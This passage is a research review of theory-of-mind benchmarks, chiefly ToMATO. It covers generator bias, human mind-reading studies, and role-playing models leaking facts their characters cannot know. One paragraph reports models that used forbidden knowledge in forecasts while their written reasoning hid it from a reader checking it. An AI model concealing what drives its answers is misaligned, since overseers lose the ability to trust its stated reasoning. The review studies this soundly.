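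The audit also helps explain an earlier result. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained very small models on questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on answers without reasoning, improved from 30.3% to 81.0% on Hi-ToM, well above GPT-4o's 69.0%. When they rewarded a slightly larger model for correct answers, its accuracy almost doubled while its responses became 88% shorter. They concluded that models may not need to work through the characters' beliefs to solve these benchmarks. That is very plausible for Hi-ToM, where one rule is nearly enough to answer the questions, but they did not test ToMATO.

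A simple further check for ToMATO would be to give a model only the question and the options, without the conversation. The question quotes the character's line, so a good model might often guess the thought behind it. If scores hardly fell, most questions would be testing the interpretation of single remarks, and models would rarely need to follow how the characters' relationship develops.

### The advantage of resembling the generating model

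Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparing Llama models with others on ToMATO is unfair, because Llama-3-70B generated the conversations and the thoughts. A model with similar training may tend to generate the same thoughts for a character and choose them as answers for that reason.

The results do not show how large this advantage is. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters came first and second, with 77.9% and 76.0%, but they were also among the largest models tested. Being a Llama model was not enough for a high score, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.2%, below two other small models of similar size, Mistral-7B (60.9%) and Gemma-2-9B (75.4%).

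The model that generated the conversations and thoughts got about a quarter of the questions wrong, because it often failed to recognise thoughts it had written when it was given only the dialogue.

The filtering may also have given GPT-4o mini an advantage, and GPT-4o may make some of the same judgments. To measure such effects, researchers could generate versions of ToMATO with different models and test every model on every version. If each model did unusually well on versions generated by itself or a closely related model, the size of the advantage would show how much scores depend on which model generated the test.

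### Questions with several defensible answers

The question about Ethan and Liam has at least two reasonable answers, but the filtering did not remove it. Gong and colleagues found the same problem when their models reasoned without seeing the answer options. Many questions in ToMATO and ToMBench are open enough that a sensible reader could reach an answer that is not among the options.

This limits how high a reader can score by understanding the characters. Suppose that a share $a$ of the questions have two equally good options, and that a perfect reader guesses between them but gets everything else right. The expected score is

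$$1 - \frac{a}{2}$$

If one question in five were like this, the perfect reader would average 90%, about the same as the people in the original test. There is no evidence that the true share is one in five, and some of the human errors were surely ordinary mistakes. But people could score 90% even if they understood the conversations almost perfectly.

To score higher than that, a model would have to predict which of two equally reasonable options Llama-3-70B wrote, perhaps from a preference for certain phrases or a habit of making characters feel "a mix of" two emotions. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B may have learned something like this. Above roughly the human level, a higher score on ToMATO could therefore mean that a model predicts another model's writing better without understanding people any better.

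## Generated thoughts compared with mental states reported by people

According to ToMATO's answer key, Ethan thinks that Liam is concerned but annoyed. Ethan is fictional, so nobody can check this with him. Llama-3-70B wrote the answer when Inner Speech prompting made it state Ethan's thought. Shinoda and colleagues say the idea came partly from a debate about whether language models could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. But a generated thought can define what a fictional character thinks and still provide little evidence about people.

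### The author decides what a character thinks

One argument for ToMATO's answer key is that Llama-3-70B is in effect the author of the character Ethan. If a novelist writes that a character is afraid, that is true in the story. Readers may find the fear unconvincing, but they have no independent facts to prove the novelist wrong.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guess What I am Thinking*, used a human author's thoughts in the same way. They took 405 thoughts of 22 characters from the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire* and had language models write each missing thought based on the scene leading up to it. Human raters judged how much of the original each attempt captured on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 3.2, depending on the model and on how much information it was given about the character.

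Xu and colleagues also chose 211 moments where the novels do not state the character's thoughts. For these, the raters compared the models' attempts with thoughts that GPT-4o had compiled from analyses by fans and literary experts. The ratings were much higher, from 3.1 to 4.4. The models were better at writing what informed readers would expect than what the novelist wrote. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4o wrote the thoughts used for comparison, and its writing probably resembles that of other models.

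This is a concern for ToMATO because Llama-3-70B wrote its whole answer key. If Llama-3-70B tends to give characters the conventional thought for their situation, a tested model can do well by guessing that thought.

#### When the model settles on a thought

Language models do not normally decide what a character feels and then keep to it, as a novelist can with a character who resents his brother. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can talk about what the character believes and wants without attributing beliefs to the program. They add that the program is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because it does not commit to one definite character in advance.

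Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot playing 20 questions. The chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers each question consistently with its earlier answers. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits. But if the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. In a footnote, they suggest that this is easily fixed by having the chatbot write down its object in a monologue the player cannot see.

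ToMATO's hidden thoughts work in much the same way. Once the model playing Ethan has written that Liam is annoyed, the sentence stays in Ethan's record of the conversation and can influence everything he says afterwards. Until then, Ethan's opinion of Liam was not fixed, and if the model had generated the thought again, it might have written that Liam was determined. Sampling each thought a hundred times would show how often the thought changes. If 60 of the samples were "annoyed" and 40 were "determined", even an ideal reader would need a clue in Ethan's next line to be right more than 60% of the time.

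### Does the thought change what the character says?

How much Ethan's line reveals depends on how strongly his thought affected it. Let $m$ be the thought, $u$ the line and $C$ the conversation so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a thought once the reader has seen the line is

$$P(m \mid u, C) = \frac{P(m \mid C)\,P(u \mid m, C)}{\sum_{m'} P(m' \mid C)\,P(u \mid m', C)}$$

where the sum covers every thought $m'$ that Ethan might have had. Suppose "annoyed" and "determined" are equally likely beforehand. If Ethan would say this line 30% of the time when he thinks Liam is annoyed and 10% of the time when he thinks Liam is determined, the line raises the probability of "annoyed" from 50% to 75%. If he would say it equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 50%, and the reader has learned nothing about the thought from the line.

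In ToMATO, the model writes the thought before the line, so the thought can shape the line. But a model's output doesn't always depend on everything in its prompt. Even when a thought and a line fit together well, the scenario and the character's goal may have produced both. A direct test would replace Ethan's thought with a different one, generate the line again and check whether readers could tell which thought came before it. The main ToMATO paper's analyses do not include such a test.

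#### Stated beliefs in the Trust Game

The closest evidence comes from a study of the Trust Game, a simple economic game. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had models play people with different ages, personalities and political views. Each character received $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it.

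Before the game, the researchers asked each model how a trait, such as age, would affect the amount people send. They compared this prediction with what the model's characters did. In some runs, they added the model's own predictions to the prompt, and in others they added altered versions. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the behaviour, where 1 means both ranked people in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

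| Beliefs in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Heavily altered | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Reminding the Llama models of their own beliefs made their behaviour more consistent, but the models mostly failed to follow altered beliefs. So a written belief may reinforce what a model would already do without being able to change it. The correlations are imprecise, because a trait with only two values, such as US citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

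The beliefs in this study were also general beliefs about how different kinds of people behave, whereas Ethan's thought is about one man at one moment. In a second experiment, the models predicted their own character's moves over several rounds, and their predictions were usually worse for rounds further ahead. This is somewhat encouraging for ToMATO, where the thought comes immediately before the line of dialogue.

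#### Survey answers and conversations

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested consistency in conversation. They surveyed role-playing models about topics such as taxes and remote work, then paired them to discuss the same topics. Another model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

The characters' agreement broadly matched their opinions, but more detailed tests showed inconsistencies. With Gemma-3-12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite opinions. However, pairs who both strongly disliked something scored only about 2.6, compared with about 4.8 for pairs who both strongly liked something. Telling characters to take a firm stance also made opposed pairs agree slightly more, when it should have made them agree less. Mooney and colleagues ran four of these more detailed tests on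 nine models, and at most one model passed each test.

The model that rated agreement might have counted a negative tone as disagreement, which would explain the low score for shared dislikes. All nine models were also much smaller than Llama-3-70B. Still, the study is a reason to check whether a character's stated attitude matches its conversation, even when both seem natural on their own.

#### The character's belief and the model's

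If Ethan's thought does shape his words, it is still only the character's belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined such beliefs in models playing historical figures such as Darwin. The study used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a network's internal activity whether the network represents a statement as true. One of the statements for Darwin was that an invisible aether carries light, which is false but was commonly believed in his time.

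A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but barely moved its internal representation of such claims towards "true". The role had some effect, because falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones he would have rejected. Further training on 300 in-character answers also changed little, and the model defended the character's false claims only 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training raised this to 62% and shifted the internal representation somewhat more.

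*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained to believe they were worthless mentioned their own needs less often than models given the opposite training. The trained beliefs persisted when the models took on other roles, though they did not change every behaviour as predicted.

ToMATO creates its characters through prompts alone, so the results for prompted role-play are the relevant ones. They mean that ToMATO's thoughts are poor evidence of what Llama-3-70B itself represents as true. They do not undermine an answer key about Ethan, because an author need not share a character's beliefs.

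### How psychologists record people's thoughts

Psychologists were studying how well people guess each other's thoughts long before ToMATO. In the early 1990s, William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to measure empathic accuracy, the ability to infer what someone is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Some researchers now prefer the term "inferential accuracy" because the ability can also be used against someone. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to win an opponent's money.

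In a typical version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, researchers film two people together in a place like a waiting room. Both then watch the video and report their own thoughts and feelings, and what they believe the other was thinking and feeling. Researchers can then compare each person's guess with the other's report, just as Ethan's guess about Liam can be compared with Liam's own thought in ToMATO.

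Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, used a version with separate observers. They interviewed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States. Each man watched a video of his interview, paused it whenever he remembered having had a thought or feeling, and typed out what it was. The researchers cut the video at those moments and showed the clips to 326 American students, who wrote down what they believed the man was thinking.

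At least three coders rated each guess against the man's own report, from 0 (different content) to 3 (the same gist). The average, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09. This was lower than in earlier studies, perhaps because the students were guessing the thoughts of strangers from another culture. But scores are low even between partners. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men scored about 20% on average when inferring their partners' thoughts.

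#### Comparing these scores with ToMATO

People scored about 90% on ToMATO's first- and second-order questions, but they only had to choose among four thoughts. Hodges and Kezer's students had to produce the thought themselves, which is far harder. ToMATO also discarded more than half of its candidate questions, often because the answer was unclear.

Even so, people's thoughts may really be harder to infer than those of ToMATO's characters. Hodges and Kezer had coders rate how closely each man's reported thought matched what he had said aloud, and the ratings averaged 0.73 out of 3. One man remembered thinking about an English word just after saying he was trying to find it, but another was thinking about a recent idea of his while telling the interviewer he didn't like to describe himself. During a conversation, people often plan dinner or wonder how their last remark sounded. ToMATO's characters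 have to produce a relevant-sounding thought before every line, so their thoughts probably wander less.

Students whose guesses were closer to common stereotypes of Middle Eastern men were also somewhat more accurate. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the stereotypes the students knew were milder than expected. Conventional guesses could also help a model infer real people's thoughts, but probably less than they would help it infer thoughts written by another model.

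A transcript of a real conversation leaves out tone of voice, which may have carried part of the speaker's meaning. Hodges and Kezer describe an earlier experiment in which people who read only a transcript did worse than people who heard the speaker, but better than people who saw the video without hearing the words. ToMATO's conversations never had sound or gestures, so presenting them as text removes no evidence.

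#### The limits of self-report

People's reports of their own thoughts can be wrong too. Shinoda and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977) as a reason to doubt self-reports. In one of its experiments, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their choices and give a plausible explanation instead.

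Their criticism is mainly of how people explain the causes of their own behavior. They accepted that people usually know what they are paying attention to and what they currently feel. A man who reports that he was annoyed during an interview is therefore more likely to be right than one who explains why he gave a particular answer, though he may still misremember the moment or leave out something embarrassing.

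The model playing Ethan writes each thought before the line of dialogue, so it doesn't have to recall the thought afterward. But Nisbett and Wilson's question about whether people can report the causes of their behavior also applies to the model, since a fluent sentence about Ethan's feelings may have little to do with what he says next. The sentence also can't misreport Ethan's feelings the way a person can misreport their own, because Ethan has no feelings apart from what is written.

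### Reports and annotations from people working together

Some datasets come from people working toward a goal. In *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), pairs of players built a material together in the block-building game Minecraft. Each usually knew only part of the recipe and had only some of the tools, so they had to share what they knew by text chat. The full dataset has 100 games and 29 players.

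Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players got matching questions. If one had to say what she was making, the other had to say what he thought she was making. Other questions were about whether a player had already made a certain material, or knew how to make it. This method records beliefs almost as they form, in answers that are easy to compare. Researchers can also check the game log to see what a player had really made.

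The players were often wrong about what the other was making. Their answers matched about 12% of the time at the start of a game and over 60% by the end. In a pilot study of 32 games, Bara and colleagues varied whether the players had the same tools and the same knowledge of the recipe.

| What differed between the players | Chat exchanges per game | Agreement about who knew what | Agreement about current task |
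|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Knowledge | 15 | 73.1% | 23.1% |
| Tools | 22 | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| Knowledge and tools | 28 | 38.5% | 30.8% |

Unequal information did not always lead to more mistakes. Players with different knowledge and different tools were better at saying what the other was doing than players with no differences, probably because they had to ask each other for help. The percentages are rough because they seem to come from only 17 to 27 pairs of answers per row. But they suggest that people who know they lack information may talk more to get it, which ToMATO's comparison of hidden and visible thoughts could miss.

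Bara and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict a player's answers from the partner's perspective. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed answers and false alarms. The best networks scored 0.54 on finished materials and 0.49 on what the other player knew, but only 0.09 on the current task, which had 21 possible answers. For finished materials, the best network used the video but not the chat. These networks are far weaker than today's language models, so the results are weak evidence about current AI. But they show that important evidence about someone's beliefs can lie outside the conversation.

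#### Search teams on video

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) uses recordings of a different joint task, in which a searcher walked through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link. After each of the 1,142 utterances in six conversations, three language models wrote down what the searcher and the director believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people did the same, and neither they nor the models saw the video.

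The two people then repeated the task with video from a camera on the searcher's head, and their new notes became the answer key. A language model counted the differences between the earlier notes and the answer key, including unsupported beliefs, which sound plausible but have no basis in the key.

| Notes by | Differences from the key | Of which unsupported beliefs | Differences judged correctly in the first conversation |
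|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1,265 | 645 | 87.6% |
| Gemma | 1,265 | 446 | 79.1% |
| People | 1,578 | 233 | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,398 | 1,510 | 72.5% |

o3-mini and Gemma did better than people on the raw totals, but the last column makes this doubtful. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, only about half of the differences in the people's notes were real. If the same error rates held throughout, people would rank first, with about 830 real differences, compared with about 1,000 for Gemma, 1,110 for o3-mini and 2,460 for Claude. This estimate is crude, because it applies error rates from one conversation to all six and ignores any differences that the judges missed. The judges also varied, since each model judged its own notes and Claude judged the people's.

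The searcher and the director never reported their beliefs, so the answer key gives two observers' well-informed opinion of those beliefs. Video can show that the searcher is in the third room, but not whether the director has realised this.

### What a generated answer key can support

ToMATO's answer key supports claims about fictional characters. If a tested model chooses "annoyed" for Ethan, it has matched the thought that Llama-3-70B wrote for him, and because Ethan is fictional, there is no better evidence of what he felt. A high score therefore shows that a model can often identify the thoughts behind dialogue written by Llama-3-70B. The claim is weaker for individual questions where the dialogue gives no sign of the thought, because choosing correctly then requires luck or familiarity with how models like Llama-3-70B write.

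The skills of inferring fictional characters' thoughts and real people's thoughts surely overlap, since anyone who can tell that a fictional friend is hiding money problems has learned something useful about real friends. But ToMATO's scores don't measure how large the overlap is, so claims about people need evidence from people. Real thoughts can stray far from the conversation, and people's words may conceal them in ways that a model would not generate.

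Researchers could measure the overlap by turning recordings from Ickes's procedure into questions like ToMATO's. The correct answer would be what a person reported thinking at a given moment, and the distractors would be that person's thoughts at other moments. If the models that did best on ToMATO also did best on these questions, ToMATO would be a reasonable substitute for the more expensive recordings. If the models ranked differently, ToMATO's scores would mainly measure how well models infer the mental states of characters written by other models.

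## Whether role-playing models keep to what their character can know

ToMATO's program deletes Liam's thoughts before passing the line to the model playing Ethan, whereas FANToM leaves what Kailey missed in the generating model's input and instructs the model not to mention it. Deletion guarantees that a model cannot copy the text, while telling a model that its character lacks the information works only if the model follows the instruction. Designers of games and social simulations face the same choice, because they often give a model a full description of a scene and have it speak as one person in it.

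### One writer or two speakers

Some of the SOTOPIA team studied an early version of this problem. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three modes:

- **Script:** one model sees both characters' goals and writes the whole conversation at once.
- **Agents:** two models take turns, and each sees only its own character's goal.
- **Mindreaders:** two models take turns, but each also sees the other character's goal.

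They generated 450 conversations in each mode with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral-8x7B, both now long out of date. GPT-4 scored how well the characters reached their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Both models scored lowest when the goals were private. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 points higher when it could see the other character's goal, and another 0.99 higher with a single writer. For Mixtral, the gains were 0.81 and 0.10. Hidden information therefore accounts for most of Mixtral's gap between the private-goal and single-writer modes, but only about a third of GPT-3.5's.

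Agents mode may also have hidden less than its description implies. In the published example, the prompt for the model playing Donovan leaves out only Benjamin's goal and still includes his secret, that he comes from a rich oil family.

In one role-play, Donovan and Benjamin are strangers at a party who want to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. In Script mode, a single model writes both characters and can see both lists, so it can have Donovan ask about Jacob. The shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through these conversations on average, compared with 39% in Agents mode, where a separate agent plays each character. When characters haggled over second-hand goods, 94% of conversations in Script mode ended with a sale, compared with only 30% in Agents mode. Scripts therefore make models look better at pursuing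 private goals than they are.

The scripts also sounded much more natural to graduate students who compared pairs of conversations, probably in part because the agents were wordy and repeated themselves. This is a problem for anyone who generates conversations for a benchmark, because the characters in the more natural conversations had an unfair advantage.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and tested it in Agents mode. The model's lines became shorter, and the judges no longer clearly preferred the scripts. It also closed 93% of sales, so it had probably learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. According to the paper's text, the training barely helped with finding mutual friends and helped much more with haggling. The scores in the appendix show the reverse, since the mutual friends score rose from 5.86 to 9.78 and the haggling score fell from 6.00 to 2.73.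 It is therefore unclear which task benefited.

The more recent agents in *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) do better than a single writer (Script mode) on some measures of dialogue quality. GPT-4o first writes down what the other character seems to believe, want, intend and feel. It then drafts several replies and picks the one that scores best for empathy, strategy and consistency. The paper attributes the improvement to the reasoning about the other character, but choosing the best of several drafts could explain much of it.

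### Scenes that differ only in the hidden fact

The prompt for Script mode contained no instruction for the writer to keep either character ignorant. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when the input clearly states what a character cannot perceive.

The curse of knowledge, which can make children fail the Sally-Anne task, also affects adults. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and the violin then ends up in another container. Adults who knew the violin was now in the red container thought Vicki less likely to look in the blue one than adults who knew only that it had moved. But the effect is small. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) presents seven larger experiments and estimates the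 effect at less than half the size first reported.

Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each in two versions that differ only in a hidden fact. In one scene, a volunteer, Mira Sen, is present when Alex says the glove is in the church. The model playing Mira receives Alex's words, labelled as something she could not hear. Someone then asks her what she found out about the item and its location. In the twin scene, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell.

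Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had Mira answer, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, it had her mention the broom and the stairwell. Mira had not heard Alex in either scene, and the model correctly answered "No" both times when asked separately whether she had.

#### How net use removes lucky guesses

A character might name the right place by guessing, so Zhang subtracts mentions of the twin's fact. For each reply,

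$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

The target is the hidden fact in the scene, and the foil is the hidden fact in its twin. $I$ is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from the fact being checked, and 0 if it names neither. The average of $D$, in percentage points, is the model's net use of information that its character should not have.

Suppose a model plays three pairs of scenes. In the first pair, it repeats the hidden fact both times. In the second, it says it doesn't know. In the third, it guesses "the basement" both times, but the basement is the hidden place only in version A.

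| Reply | $D$ in version A | $D$ in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the hidden fact | 1 | 1 |
| Says it does not know | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses "the basement" | 1 | −1 |

The average is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 - 1}{6} \approx 0.33$$

or 33 points. Simply counting correct mentions would give three out of six, or 50%, because it would include the lucky guess.

A program scores the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Two people checked samples of the replies and agreed with the program in 773 of 782 cases. A reply needs to name only the object or the place to count. Requiring both lowers the main results by 18 or 19 points, but they remain around 50.

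### What the characters gave away

The first study used 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for English speech that the character could not hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the fact, so the models were getting it from the text.

The two figures don't show that hearing is a harder limit for models to keep to than language, because the input marked the two limits differently. It labelled each remark the character couldn't hear, but for foreign speech it only listed the languages the character knew. When both kinds of speech were labelled the same way, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than foreign speech. That leak fell by 25.8 points when the scene description said that the character could not hear.

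Most models correctly identified what the character could perceive. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 did so in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the scenes they got right was 68.4 points, about the same as overall. For unheard speech, nine models did equally well, but Phi-4 was right only 34% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano 54%, so misreading the label explains some of their leaks. Some replies acknowledged the limit on what the character could know and still used information beyond it. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", then mentioned the parking lot.

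Net use also varied with the wording of the question. It was 81.7 points when a companion asked what the speakers had said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

Stating plainly that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, but only three models then fell below 20 points. Larger models were no better at keeping to what the character could know. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points for the smallest version to 82.7 for one about eleven times its size. The smallest versions may have been worse at understanding or repeating the foreign speech, which would make them seem better at keeping to the character's knowledge than they are.

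#### Actions, private messages and searches

A second study added actions the character could not see and messages it could not read. It also tested whether the hidden fact affected where characters searched. Four of the models chose between two places, and Zhang measured how much more often they picked a place when the hidden fact pointed to it than when it pointed to the other. A character who did not know the fact should pick the place equally often in both cases.

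| What the character missed | Net use in speech, 11 models | Shift in search choices, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Speech it could not hear | 74.7 | 63.3 |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| An action it could not see | 60.6 | 49.2 |
| A private message to someone else | 72.0 | 55.5 |

The characters in the speech results came from four invented communities, so the models could not have read about them in training. The search results resemble a failed Sally-Anne task in which the model plays Sally and has her look in the box.

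The leaks also lasted. After four unrelated exchanges, with the original event still in the conversation, net use remained between 51 and 71 points.

### Better models and different formats

Zhang also tested six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The first two columns of figures give their net use in the first study. The last two come from a later experiment on unheard speech, which used the second study's way of presenting a scene and then the first study's.

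| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Second study's format | First study's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

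Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the first study. In about 99% of control replies, they passed on information that their characters did have, so they weren't just refusing to answer. These models got only the direct question about what the speakers had said, which caused the most leaks. On that question, the 11 smaller models reached 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech, so the difference between the proprietary and smaller models is even larger than the main results suggest.

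The format experiment shows that a model can keep to what its character knows with one prompt format but not with another. Zhang changed four features of the prompt without changing what the character could hear: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing only the description or only the layout had no effect, but changing all four raised net use from 0 to 21 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more after any single change.

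The scores of two open-weight models changed much more. The new layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to about 60 points, and the new character description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. When Zhang repeated the test on 96 new scenes, the same changes raised their scores to 96 and 72. Someone who tried only the second study's format would have concluded that both models could keep to what their characters knew.

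### Why the models leak

Fiction writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things their characters don't notice. Zhang suggests that models may continue a scene in the same way, as a writer who knows everything. If so, asking a model to write a line as the scene's author should cause about as many leaks as asking it to play the character. Consistent with this, when the open-weight models wrote as the author, their net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only 6 points lower than in role-play in each case.

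*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) includes examples of narrators making this kind of mistake. In a retelling of *Toy Story*, the instructions specified that none of the toys had heard of Buzz Lightyear yet, but the narrator wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear", which gives away his name.

But similar rates of leaking do not prove a common cause, and Zhang did not examine the models' internal activity. Developers also train chatbots to answer questions helpfully, which may be why a direct request for the content produced so many more leaks.

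Letting models reason before answering helped some but not others. In seven open-weight models, it made no clear difference for foreign speech and lowered net use of unheard speech by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 points to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, with net use rising from 63 points to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character did not understand the language, but its reply still had him say where the wallet was. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 26.0 points to 3.0.

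### Filtering the input

The most reliable fix was to give the model only what its character could observe. In Zhang's version, a program keeps every event the character can observe in full and reduces the others to the part the character can see. If Alex hides a glove where Mira can't see it, the model playing Mira is told only that he seems to be putting something away.

This filter lowered net use in the second study from 60.7 points to zero. This was expected, because a model cannot repeat a fact it never received and the measure cancels out guesses. The more useful result is that the characters used permitted information as often as before and still reported the visible part of an event every time. When the program deleted whole events instead, they reported the visible part only 32% of the time.

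Asking a model to filter the information itself was less reliable. With one prompt, the model listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list. This cut leaks by 65% on average, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for speech in a foreign language. In another method, the model rewrote the scene from the character's point of view, but it often removed things the character knew. For example, Qwen3.8-27B wrote only that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

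To filter a scene, a program needs correct information about who perceived what. This is easy to get from a game that already tracks it, but harder to get from a novel. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the facts in eight novels with the characters who could know them, and checked the labels by hand. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for instance, Inspector Lestrade was not in the room when Holmes made one of his deductions, so the model playing Lestrade should not receive it. GPT-5 mini correctly declined to answer 81.2% of questions about things its character could not know when it had the labels, compared with 49.8% without them.

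Even with the labels, the model answered nearly a fifth of the questions it should have declined. It may have guessed from the multiple-choice options or already known the novels.

### Knowledge from training

Filtering the input cannot remove what a model learned in training. For that knowledge, developers can usually rely only on instructions, and three studies from 2026 found that these instructions often fail.

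Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had models play 40 real and fictional people and asked them about things those people could not know, such as modern inventions. When asked whether the character would know about the subject, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "No" 86.9% of the time. When asked a factual question about the same kind of subject, it chose "I cannot answer that question" only 45.2% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0% and 64.4%. The first figure for each model may overstate its ability, because "No" was the correct answer to every question of that type.

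In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the models' own knowledge affected their characters in a way that was harder to see. The researchers told models that the person they were playing had never heard of a product, ingredient or organisation. The characters always denied knowing it when asked, but they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Some of this difference may arise because invented names can sound less appealing. Comparing the ratings with those of people who had never heard of either item would help to settle this.

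Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar problem in forecasting. They told nine models to predict events using only knowledge from before January 2023. The models still did much better on events that had happened before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The models rarely mentioned forbidden facts in their reasoning, so a reader checking it would have found little wrong. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, because models whose training ended at different times did poorly on different questions. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier.

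### Consequences for benchmarks

By these standards, ToMATO's design is sound. The characters' goals and thoughts are invented, so the models cannot have learned them in training, and they are deleted from the other character's input. One weakness is that Llama-3-70B plays both characters. The model playing Ethan may guess Liam's thoughts unusually well because it would have written similar ones. Using different models for the two characters would show whether sharing a model makes false beliefs rarer.

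FANToM took a greater risk by relying on an instruction, especially with 2023 models. Its later checks should catch Kailey mentioning the retriever outright after returning, but they could miss a subtler leak, such as Kailey happening to ask about health problems common in retrievers.

Deleting information prevents leaks, but it does not make a model good at inferring what it cannot see. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated over five issues, each with a private table showing how much it valued every outcome. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, but 76.6% of the deals did not include it, about as many as if the models had picked acceptable deals at random.

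The researchers then gave the transcripts to models that had not taken part, and gave each model its own value table. The models identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% when it was reversed. The transcripts were identical, so the models must have been projecting their own preferences onto the negotiator. Some of ToMATO's false beliefs may arise this way, with the model playing Ethan assuming that Liam wants what Ethan wants.

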